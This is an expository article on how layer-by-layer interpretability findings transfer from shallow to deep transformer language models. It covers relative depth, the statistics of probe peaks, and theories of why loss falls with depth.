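# Depth resolution and the transfer of layer-by-layer findings from shallow to deep language models

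## Layers, depth and the claims made about them

A large language model takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers that have the same design but separately learned weights. Interpretability research studies what happens inside that stack. Many of its findings are about where in the stack something happens, for example that a model's answer becomes fixed around the middle, or that a grammatical property becomes readable a third of the way up.

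Many of these places were identified in small models, which take less compute to run and are easier to analyze. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied simplified transformers with at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. They hoped to find simple patterns that would later apply to larger models. GPT-2 small, a common subject of later work, has 12 layers. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers for an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026. Applying a result about layer 6 of GPT-2 small to Kimi K3 requires a rule for converting the layer number.

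### Inside a layer

A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received and leave the rest of it alone. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps for the Llama and Qwen models, and they combine into one line:

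h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream after l layers, a(l) is what the next layer's attention adds, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. The stream starts as the embedding, h(0), a vector the model looks up for each token. Attention takes a rescaled copy of h(l) as input, and the MLP takes a rescaled copy of h(l) + a(l). In the Pythia family of research models, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark note in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), attention and the MLP run in parallel. After the last layer, an output map turns the stream into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

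Applying the update at every layer makes the final stream the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. Layer 50 can therefore read what layer 3 wrote directly, unless a layer in between has cancelled it by writing its negative. A layer can read only the output of earlier layers, but its number is weak evidence of which ones it does read. The stream also has the same width throughout, so a researcher can take a vector from one depth and use it at another.

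Some recent models change the update. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, carry a stream four times as wide as a layer's input and mix its four parts between layers with a matrix that depends on the input. The one-line formula no longer holds exactly for these models, and "skipping a layer" becomes ambiguous, because it could mean dropping only the layer's own output or dropping the mixing too.

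### How researchers measure a layer

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the activations at one layer. Repeating this at every layer gives a layer profile, which plots a measured quantity against depth. High accuracy means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) warn in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that probes can rely on features with no connection to the model's performance.

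The logit lens applies the final output map to h(l), as if all the remaining layers added nothing. nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, and found that a 48-layer GPT-2 forms a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle and then refines it. The method fails on some other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Their tuned lens corrects h(l) before applying the output map. Each layer has its own correction, a matrix A(l) and an offset b(l), which they train to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

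Deleting a layer sets h(l+1) equal to h(l), leaving the stream unchanged. Lad and colleagues measure the damage as the KL divergence between the altered model's prediction and the original model's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one of the saved activations replacing its own. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries some information about the landmark. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual practice as repeating this layer by layer and plotting the effect as a line. Causal tracing is the version in which the researcher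 corrupts the input, originally by adding random noise to the embeddings, and then restores activations from a clean run.

### Five kinds of layerwise claim

All these tools produce a curve over the layers, and researchers draw quite different claims from such curves.

The simplest claim identifies a peak, the layer where a probe works best. For example, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe for distinguishing test prompts from real use works best 96% of the way through the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The peak is only one point on the curve of probe performance across layers. Where the top of that curve is nearly flat, a little noise can move the peak a long way, and a deep model has many more layers where it could fall.

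A boundary claim is a claim that behaviour changes at a particular depth. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the model. Many curves change more gradually, so researchers have to choose a threshold to locate the boundary. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, place one of their boundaries where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and a different fraction would give a different layer.

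Claims about the order of events do not depend on the exact layer where each event occurs. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference, from joining tokens into words and names to sharpening the final prediction. These stages could occur in the same order in a deep model even if each began at an unexpected depth. However, the model needs enough layers for the order to be visible, since a layer profile cannot show which of two events came first if both fall within the same layer.

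Other claims concern the shape of the whole profile. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tracks how tree-like the geometry of the activations is across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the measure varies with the input in the early layers, stays on a long plateau through the middle and drops steeply at the end. A shape is more robust than a peak because it draws on all the layers. However, to overlay the curve of a 28-layer model on that of an 80-layer one, a researcher has to stretch it and so assume that equal fractions of depth correspond.

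Finally, an effect may be concentrated in few layers. When *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) ran a patching experiment at different layers of gemma-4-31B-it, a 62-layer model from Google, layer 37 was the only tested position that gave an interpretable effect. "Few" can mean a small number of layers or a small share of them, and the same number is a smaller share of a deeper model. Three layers are a quarter of a 12-layer model but less than 4% of an 80-layer one.

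### Relative depth and depth resolution

Relative depth is a layer's index divided by the number of layers, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 0.5. Papers calculate it slightly differently. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) numbers the layers from zero and divides by one less than their total, which puts the first layer at exactly 0 and the last at exactly 1. Hu and colleagues also number from zero but add one before dividing by the total. The sixth layer of 12 is at 0.45 under the first convention and 0.50 under the second, while the fortieth of 80 is at 0.49 and 0.50, so the choice matters mainly in shallow models. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* cautions that two layers at the same relative depth need not perform the same computation.

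Depth resolution is the smallest possible difference in relative depth between two layers of a model, equal to one divided by its number of layers. A single layer is 8.3% of a 12-layer model and 1.25% of an 80-layer one. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took measurements at seven relative depths, from 0.60 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05. One layer of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B is 6.25% of its depth, which is larger than those steps, so 0.75 and 0.80 both fell on layer 12 and the seven depths gave only six distinct measurements.

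Coarse depth resolution can hide a stage of processing completely. A stage that fills 5% of a model's depth spans 4 layers in an 80-layer model, 1.6 in a 32-layer model and 0.6 in a 12-layer model. In the 12-layer model, no layer belongs to that stage alone, so any layer-by-layer profile mixes its trace with those of neighbouring stages. Failing to see the stage there is weak evidence that it does not exist. This assumes that the stage's length scales with the model's depth. A stage that always takes one layer would fill 8.3% of the 12-layer model and could easily be missed in the 80-layer one.

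### How many layers models have

The table gives layer counts for model families that appear often in this literature, and for three large open models of 2026.

| Family | Layers, by parameter count | One layer as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M: 12; 355M: 24; 774M: 36; 1.5B: 48 | 8.3% to 2.1% |
| Pythia | 410M: 24; 1B: 16; 1.4B: 24; 2.8B: 32; 6.9B: 32 | 6.3% to 3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B: 28; 7B: 28; 14B: 48; 32B: 64 | 3.6% to 1.6% |
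| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 32; 70B: 80; 405B: 126 | 3.1% to 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B: 43 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T: 61 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T: 93 | 1.1% |

A model with more parameters does not necessarily have more layers. Pythia-1B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia-410M but a third fewer layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has more layers than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Developers can also add parameters by widening the residual stream, which has 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 for each layer's input in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They can also give each layer many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 256 of these experts in each layer and selects 6 per token.

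A comparison between a "small" and a "large" model may therefore involve no change in depth, or a change in the wrong direction. Architecture can also complicate the comparison. The 40-layer network in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) consists of a 20-layer encoder followed by a 20-layer decoder, so a boundary at half depth could simply reflect that design and would be poor evidence that training produces such boundaries by itself.

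### Three rules for carrying a layer across

If a researcher first sees a change after layer 6 of a 12-layer model, where should the same change appear in an 80-layer model?

It could reappear at the same index, after layer 6. That would make sense if the computation has to start from the raw tokens and takes a fixed number of steps, as joining word pieces might.

A finding from a shallow model could reappear at the same fraction of depth in a deeper one. In the 12-layer model, the residual stream is visible only between layers, so a change that is absent after layer 5 and present after layer 6 happened between 5/12 and 6/12 of the model's depth. That range corresponds to layers 34 to 40 of the 80-layer model, and the 12-layer result gives no basis for choosing among those seven. Nostalgebraist's post offers a reason to expect this rule. Training usually penalises large weights, which favours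 many small changes over one big one, so a model will tend to spread a computation over as many layers as it has.

A finding at layer 6 of a 12-layer model could instead reappear at the same distance from the output. In an 80-layer model that would be layer 74, which also has six layers after it. Computation that prepares the final prediction might behave like this.

Measuring where the same change appears in models of different depth would separate these rules, preferably through a family sweep, which repeats the measurement on several sizes of one model family, where training data and design vary less. If the layer at which the change first appears is plotted against the number of layers, the same-index rule predicts a flat line at 6, the same-fraction rule a line through the origin with a slope of roughly one half, and the same-distance rule a line with a slope of one that stays six layers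 below the top. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the predictions are layer 6, layers 21 to 24, and layer 42, which are hard to confuse. In a 16-layer model they are layer 6, layers 7 to 8, and layer 10, so an error of one layer could make the result match the wrong rule. Comparing Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-7B cannot separate the rules, because the two models have the same number of layers and all three rules give the same answer.

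Different parts of the stack may follow different rules. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model they tested, whatever its depth, which fits the same-index rule for that layer. When Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. The evaluation-awareness peak fits none of the rules, since it is near the end of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B but in the first few layers of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B.

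## What a few layers or a few models can establish

The evaluation-awareness peak may really sit at such different depths in the two Qwen 2.5 models, but the difference could also be noise, because measuring every layer and reporting the highest value will always produce a peak somewhere. Simple statistics show how large such effects can be, whichever method produced the layer profile.

### The highest of many layers

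Suppose that a probe is equally accurate at every layer, and that each measurement equals the true accuracy plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The highest of L such measurements exceeds the true accuracy by σ × e(L) on average, where e(L) is the expected maximum of L independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A good approximation is:

e(L) ≈ Φ⁻¹((L − 0.375) / (L + 0.25))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The exact values are 1.63 for 12 layers and 2.43 for 80. An accuracy of 70% on 500 test items has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the peak would be 3.3 points too high in a 12-layer model and 4.9 points too high in an 80-layer one. The deeper model would look 1.6 points better even though neither profile has a real peak.

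Noise also affects where the peak falls. Aiersilan's *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) scores each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of questions, a linear probe peaked at layer 19 with 0.997 and a small neural network peaked at layer 25 with 0.998. The two peaks are about a fifth of the model's depth apart, but their scores differ by only 0.001. On a set of artificial statements, the scores reached 1.000 at several late layers, which Aiersilan notes makes the location of the peak "arbitrary".

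Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the cost of choosing a layer by its test score. They probed the internal stages of six models of brain recordings and defined a selection penalty:

π = max M(s) − M(ŝ)

M(s) is the test score at stage s, and ŝ is the stage that scores best on separate validation data. The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, whether the chosen stage appeared to beat the model's output stage depended on the penalty. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a much smaller bias, between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task, when they probed 16 language models for the spelling of words. The gap may arise partly because the validation and test recordings in the brain data often belong to different people, so the best stage can really differ between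 them.

Choosing the layer on separate data removes the upward bias. Acharya and colleagues split their words into three groups, chose the layer for each group by its accuracy on the other two, and averaged the results. The separation was incomplete because they had trained the probes used to choose each layer partly on the group being tested.

A researcher who only wants to compare models can instead search the same number of layers in each, which leaves the bias in place but makes it similar across models. A July 2026 replication did this with 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. It followed up a 2025 finding that, while copying out a sentence, Anthropic's Claude models represent an unrelated word more strongly in their activations when told to think about it than when told not to.

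For each of 50 words, the replicators built a concept vector by taking the activations on the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for the other words. They then measured how closely the residual stream aligned with that vector at each layer while the model copied 50 sentences. Their score was the gap between the two instructions at the layer where it was largest, divided by the gap's standard deviation across sentences. They searched for that layer at the same 19 evenly spaced relative depths in every model, matching the number of layers in the shallowest one.

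When told to think about a word, all 14 models represented it above the baseline for unrelated words. The gap showed no clear trend with size in the Qwen or Gemma models, although the replicators could not rule one out with so few models per family. Searching every layer would have favoured the deeper models only slightly. Averaging over 50 sentences reduces the noise to about 0.14 of the standard deviation, so searching 80 independent layers instead of 19 would add only about 0.08 to the score.

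### Neighbouring layers as repeated observations

The values 1.63 and 2.43 assume independent errors. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so measurements at neighbouring layers usually have similar errors, particularly when they use the same prompts. The search bias is therefore smaller than the formula gives, and 80 layers provide far fewer than 80 independent observations.

If the errors of neighbouring layers have correlation r, those of layers two apart have correlation r², and so on, then an average over L layers is about as precise as an average over this many independent ones:

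L_eff = L(1 − r) / (1 + r)

Suppose that the correlation between layers fades over a fixed fraction f of the model's depth, so that neighbouring layers in a model with L layers have correlation r = exp(−1/(fL)). With f = 0.1, a 12-layer model has r = 0.43 and an effective number of layers of 4.7, while an 80-layer model has r = 0.88 and an effective number of 5.0. As L grows, the effective number approaches 1/(2f), or 5 here. The deeper model therefore shows the profile in finer detail but provides almost no more independent evidence about the profile's overall shape.

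If correlation instead faded over a fixed number of layers, r would stay at 0.43 and the 80-layer model would have an effective number of 31.5. Researchers therefore need to estimate r in each model after subtracting the smooth trend across layers, because that trend would otherwise look like correlated error.

The block bootstrap does not assume a particular form of correlation. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used it to test whether layers at matching depths in different models are more alike than other pairs of layers. For each pair of models, they built a matrix of the similarity between every layer of one and every layer of the other, then compared the average near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. A t-test that treated every cell as independent gave p-values of at most 0.0000008 for every pair of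 their 24 models. However, the cells are not independent, because all the cells in a row involve the same layer and adjacent rows involve neighbouring layers.

To allow for this, they cut each matrix into overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 cells and drew blocks at random, with replacement, to build a new matrix of the original size. This kept the similarity between neighbouring cells but scrambled any large-scale pattern. They repeated this 100,000 times per matrix and counted how often a scrambled matrix showed a difference as large as the real one. The largest p-value rose to 0.0048, about 6,000 times the t-test's, and to 0.015 with blocks of 10 by 10. The finding held for every pair of models, but a weaker one might not have.

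The same method works for a single layer profile, with runs of consecutive layers as the blocks. The runs must be longer than the distance over which errors are correlated, but short enough that the profile contains many of them. If that distance is a tenth of the depth, it is 8 layers in an 80-layer model, so runs of 5 would be too short. A 12-layer model has only three separate runs of 4, which is too few for a reliable test.

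### Few sizes and few families

A family sweep may include only three or four models. If the measured quantity has no relation to size, all n! orderings of n models are equally likely, so the chance of a perfect increase with size is:

p = 1/n!

| Sizes in the sweep | Chance of a perfect increase | Chance of a perfect order in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
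| 5 | 0.008 | 0.017 |

With three model sizes, a test that uses only the order of the results cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even if the results rise or fall consistently with size. Four sizes can be enough if the researcher predicted the direction in advance; otherwise, at least five are necessary. A straight-line fit through three points can give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, which three points cannot confirm.

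*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports the median best layer across datasets for detecting hallucinations (false statements by a model) in three sizes of Qwen3. At one of the two token positions it covers, the best layers were 19 of 28, 25 of 36 and 53 of 64. Their relative depths rise from 0.68 to 0.69 to 0.83, while their distances from the final layer are 9, 11 and 11. The paper concludes that the best layer's distance from the end is more stable than its relative depth.

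That conclusion depends heavily on the largest model. Starting from layer 19 of 28, the same-distance rule predicts layer 27 in the 36-layer model and the same-fraction rule predicts layer 24, so the observed layer 25 is slightly closer to the same-fraction rule. Only the 64-layer model clearly supports the same-distance rule, which predicts layer 55, while the same-fraction rule predicts layer 43. The results also vary between datasets. At the other token position, the median distance from the end was 15 layers on one dataset and 3 on another, a spread as large as the difference between the two predictions for the 64-layer model.

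Adding another model family can help more than adding another size. If two families were independent, the chance of a perfect increase across three sizes in both would be 1/36, or 0.028. But developers use similar designs and overlapping training data, so the families are not fully independent.

Acharya and colleagues found that asking about a word's spelling makes the answer easier to read from the activations, and that this effect grows with the number of parameters. They checked the trend by shuffling the model sizes 100,000 times, by estimating the slope within families, and by resampling whole families instead of single models. The trend passed all three checks on each of the four tasks where asking made the most difference. They still caution that their 16 models come from only seven families and that size is confounded with training choices.

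### Width, data and depth change together

Even a clear trend across a model family may not be due to depth, because width can increase with it. The four GPT-2 models have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, and their residual streams have 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600 dimensions, so the correlation between depth and width is 0.998. In a regression that includes both, a correlation of c multiplies the standard error of each estimated effect by 1/√(1 − c²), which is about 18 here. With only four models, that is too much uncertainty to tell whether depth or width is responsible for the trend.

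Some pairs of models separate depth from width better. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B can show an effect of depth, since they have 16 and 24 layers and both have 2,048 dimensions, although they also differ in their number of attention heads. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B can show an effect of width, since they differ in width but both have 32 layers. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have 48 and 64 layers and the same stream width, but the larger model's MLPs are twice as wide, so comparing the two doesn't isolate depth.

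Models in the same family can also differ in how they were trained. The Pythia models all trained on the same text in the same order, but Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training them partly on the outputs of larger models. In a sweep from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B, training method therefore varies along with depth.

Pooling families does not always solve the problem. Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, trained eight image-recognition networks from three families and asked whether accuracy depends more on the number of layers or on the average length of the paths through the network. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with layer count and 0.93 with path length. These fell to 0.78 and 0.74 after controlling for the other measure, and they concluded that their sample could not separate the two. Their definitions make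 this almost unavoidable, because only differences between families could separate the measures. In one family the two are identical, in another path length is exactly half the layer count plus one, and the third family has only one model.

More prompts cannot make up for having few models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) gives narrow intervals for its depth measure, based on 100 resamples of 10,000 text passages. The paper notes that these intervals account only for the choice of text. Training the same model again from a different random start could still change the result.

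### Peaks between the sampled layers

Measuring every layer of a deep model can be expensive, so many studies measure only some of them. If the measured layers are s layers apart and a peak is w layers wide, with w smaller than s, a peak at a random position falls entirely between them with this probability:

P(miss) = 1 − w/s

The table applies this to an 80-layer model with a peak 4 layers wide, assuming the measurements are evenly spaced from the first layer to the last.

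| Layers measured | Distance between them | Chance of missing the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.8 layers | 80% |
| 9 | 9.9 layers | 59% |
| 12 | 7.2 layers | 44% |
| 19 | 4.4 layers | 9% |
| 80 | 1 layer | 0% |

The spacing between measured layers must be no wider than the narrowest peak of interest, and about half as wide to show the peak's shape. Measuring the same number of layers in every model equalises the search bias, but it widens the spacing in deeper models and so makes narrow peaks easier to miss there. A researcher can start with a coarse grid and then measure every layer around the highest points, but this will miss any peak that did not raise the measurements on the coarse grid.

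*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses five depths for its main measurements and nine for a larger replication, checks some results at every layer, and claims agreement between models only to within the grid spacing. Acharya and colleagues are similarly cautious about their 12 layers per model. On one task, the median depth at which the answer became more readable than the word's own tokens was 0.77 in the eight smaller models and 0.59 in the eight larger ones (p = 0.0009). They declined to call this a finding because their grid could not resolve differences below about 0.08 and the other tests of the same trend were not significant.

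The range of the grid matters as well as its spacing. Armstrong and colleagues say that 65–70% of depth is universally the best place to read whether an answer is correct. Their evidence is a search between 60% and 90% of depth in five models with at most 32 layers. Llama-3.2-1B peaked at 60%, the edge of that range, so its true peak could be earlier. That layer scored best on the validation data but reached only 44.7% accuracy on the test data, while they report 53.2% for the same model at 75% of depth. The other four peaks lie inside the range, which is some evidence for a common region in models of this size but weak support for a universal rule.

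### How to report a peak

A single layer number omits most of this uncertainty, but a bootstrap over prompts can estimate part of it. The researcher draws a new set of prompts from the original set with replacement, recalculates the whole layer profile, and finds the peak again. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95% of the peak positions gives an interval for the peak.

Each bootstrap repetition has to search for the peak layer again. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which measures the effects of selected attention heads, keeps the original selection fixed in its bootstrap and describes its intervals as conditional on that choice. Fixing the peak layer in the same way would give an interval for the height of the peak but not for its position.

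The number of prompts can matter more than the number of layers. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) scores how well a model's activations separate two kinds of prompt, using 16 prompt pairs. The median 95% interval was 3.36 units wide, close to the paper's threshold of 3.5. The original scores also tended to be too high, because the method picks the direction that best separates those particular pairs.

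In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much causal effects vary between prompts. When they patched individual connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an effect was often about half its mean. Averaging over n prompts then leaves a relative error of about 0.5/√n, or 5% with 100 prompts. A faster method that estimates the effects from gradients often had a standard deviation larger than the mean, which implies an error of more than 10% with the same 100 prompts.

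Méloux and colleagues also searched repeatedly for circuits, the sets of connections that together produce a behaviour, using a resampled set of prompts each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. The circuits varied more in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B than in the 12-layer GPT-2 small, but two models are too few to establish that depth was the reason. The researchers recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

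Researchers also need to say which peak they mean, because the peak of an average profile can differ from the typical peak of the individual profiles. *From Concentration to Differentiation and Back* (2026), which locates peaks across budgets instead of layers, found that reasonable definitions could give peaks that differed by a factor of four. With layers, if half the prompts peak at layer 20 and half at layer 60, the median peak could fall around layer 40, where no prompt peaks.

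Publishing the whole profile lets readers see such cases. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) plots its profiles with a 95% band from resampled stimuli. It is also useful to plot the profile of an untrained copy of the network, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and even causal methods can give plausible results on random networks. Jeon and colleagues found that an early peak in a model they had built also appeared in the untrained version, so training could not have caused it.

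Finally, researchers can report every layer that they cannot distinguish from the best one. They subtract each layer's score from the best layer's score in every resample, then keep the layers for which the 95% interval of the difference includes zero. Both scores should come from the same prompts, because the difference is more precise when their errors are correlated. If each score has standard error σ and the errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 0.02, this is 0.028 for independent errors but only 0.009 when ρ = 0.9. Choosing the best layer on half of the prompts and comparing it with the others on the other half avoids exaggerating its lead.

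The resulting set can be wide. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 across the layers tested from three eighths of the depth onwards. Each layer's score came from the direction in its activations that best detected the concept. When the paper chose that direction on one part of its held-out data and scored it on another, the best layer changed in only one case, from layer 14 of a LLaMA model to layer 16, which scored 0.002 higher. When scores vary this little between layers, a difference of several layers between two models' peaks would be weak evidence that the concept had moved.

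## Theory: what added layers do to each layer's contribution

How far a peak should move when a model gets deeper depends on what the added layers contribute. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of that contribution. They make different predictions about the residual stream and about how fast a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) falls with depth.

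### Three accounts of depth

In the composition account, each layer builds something more abstract from what earlier layers produced, for instance syntax first, then meaning, then reasoning. A deeper model has the same early layers as a shallow one and adds more abstract layers after them. Simple inputs need only the early layers, so their vectors should stop changing partway through the model.

In the smooth-path account, a token's vector follows a continuous curve from the embedding to the final prediction, and each layer moves the vector one short, straight step along that curve. With more layers, the steps are shorter and follow the curve more closely. Successive steps should point in similar directions.

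In the averaging account, each layer makes its own noisy estimate of the entire change required in the vector and adds a small share of that estimate to the stream. As the shares accumulate, their errors partly cancel. Successive updates are only slightly similar.

| Account | Deeper model at the same layer index | Deeper model at the same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | The same representation | A more abstract representation |
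| Smooth path | An earlier point on the curve | The same point, after more and shorter steps |
| Averaging | A smaller share of the total change | The same share of the total change, with less noise |

Composition would support the same-index rule for transferring findings, while the other two accounts would support the same-fraction rule. Under averaging, however, only the stream's overall progress carries over. Because all the layers make the same kind of estimate, layer 6 of 12 has no particular counterpart in an 80-layer model.

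### Why averaging makes loss fall as 1/L

In an averaging model with L layers, let e(i) be the error in layer i's estimate, with a typical size of σ. The layer contributes only 1/L of its estimate, so it adds an error of e(i)/L. The error in the final vector is the sum of these:

E = (e(1) + e(2) + … + e(L)) / L

If every layer made the same error, E would equal that error at any depth. If the errors are independent and average to zero, their squares add. There are L of them, each with a squared size of σ²/L²:

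E² ≈ L × σ²/L² = σ²/L

The final error is therefore about σ/√L. Liu and colleagues assume that training has brought the final vector close to the point where loss is lowest. The slope is zero there, so a small error raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. The part of the loss that depends on depth then falls as 1/L, so going from 24 layers to 48 halves it.

The smooth-path account predicts that the loss falls much faster with depth. A straight step of length 1/L misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to 1/L². If these errors are independent, L of them add up to √L × 1/L², or 1/L^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/L³. Doubling the depth would cut this part of the loss to an eighth. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 1/L and the loss would fall as 1/L².

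This prediction holds only once training has converged. Before that, each layer's failure to learn its own step adds an error of about 1/L, and the loss falls as 1/L, just as it does under averaging.

Errors in a real model are unlikely to be fully independent. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, split the loss of a simplified attention model exactly into a part that depth can remove and a part that it cannot:

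loss = C + (A − C)/L

A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. As the number of layers L grows, the loss term (A − C)/L shrinks, but C, the error the layers share, remains. When Peng and colleagues trained the model to average the labels of the two context tokens most similar to a query, A − C and C both levelled off with depth, and the loss approached its floor at a rate close to 1/L.

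They had built this model with every layer reading the same fixed inputs and contributing with a weight of 1/L, so its layers could only average. They saw similar signs of 1/L scaling after relaxing some of these constraints, but caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

### Hidden states in trained models

To see which account fits real models, Liu and colleagues ran Pythia models on about two million tokens of web text and measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's vector. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, but most middle layers turned it by small angles of similar size.

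They then compared each token's sequence of angles with two idealised patterns. In one, the token's vector turned about 26 degrees at every middle layer, and in the other it stopped turning after the first few layers. The even pattern roughly fit 99.6% of tokens. The remaining 0.4% stopped early, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. This is evidence against composition, which predicts that the many easy tokens in ordinary text would also stop early. But an angle measures only how much a vector changes, so layers that turn it equally far could still be doing different things.

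In the Pythia models, the first and last layers turned the vector by a similarly large angle regardless of model depth, while the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly in proportion to 1/L. Qwen 2.5 and OPT, an older model family, gave broadly similar results, except that OPT's last layer did not turn the vector by a large angle on average.

Shrinking turns fit both the smooth-path and averaging accounts, but the directions of neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, which favours averaging. A weak correlation is enough for averaging to work. If every update has length 1 and any two are 84 degrees apart, they share a component with a squared length of 0.1. Over 12 layers, the shared components add up to a squared length of 14.4 and the unshared ones to 10.8. Over 80 layers, the figures are 640 and 72, so the shared part is much larger.

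### The loss of the Chinchilla models

Liu and colleagues also estimated how loss depends on depth from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments, which varied model size and the amount of training data. They fitted a sum of separate terms for width m, number of layers L and training tokens D:

loss = a/m^α + b/L^β + c/D^γ + minimum loss

Removing the 40 results with the highest loss left 203, which gave a depth exponent β of 1.2 ± 0.3. Replacing L with L − 2 to leave out the first and last layers gave 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to the 1 that averaging predicts. The exponent of 3 expected for a fully trained smooth path is six standard errors above the first estimate, which is strong evidence against such a path if the formula is right.

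The fitted exponent depends heavily on the formula, because depth in the Chinchilla models grows roughly as the 0.67 power of width, and the data alone do not separate the effects of depth and width well. The size of the exponent's uncertainty is also unclear. Resampling the same 203 results gave an exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, one-fifteenth of the standard error from the original fit.

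### A teacher and its students

Liu and colleagues built small networks with residual connections but no attention to study a case where they knew the right account in advance. They trained "students" with 6 to 48 layers to match the probabilities produced by a 128-layer "teacher" with random weights. The teacher's vectors followed a smooth path if all its layers had the same weights. If each layer had its own random weights, the vectors followed something like a random walk, which a student cannot approximate with a few smooth steps.

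With the random-walk teacher, the students' loss fell at close to 1/L. Their updates were even across layers, shrank as 1/L and were almost perpendicular to those of neighbouring layers, much like the updates in the language models. With the smooth teacher, the loss exponent was near 1 early in training and rose towards 3. The researchers then gave each student block an extra half-step, which helps it follow a smooth curve. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher but stayed near 1 with the random-walk teacher, so the two were different regimes.

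The experiment also shows how the accounts could be confused. When the smooth teacher's probabilities were sharply peaked, the students learned slowly, and the exponent was still near 1 when training stopped. Next-token probabilities are also often sharply peaked, so an exponent near 1 in a language model could come from a smooth path that the model has not fully learned. The weak correlation between updates doesn't rule this out, because neighbouring updates were far from parallel even in students of the smooth teacher.

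### Groups of layers with different functions

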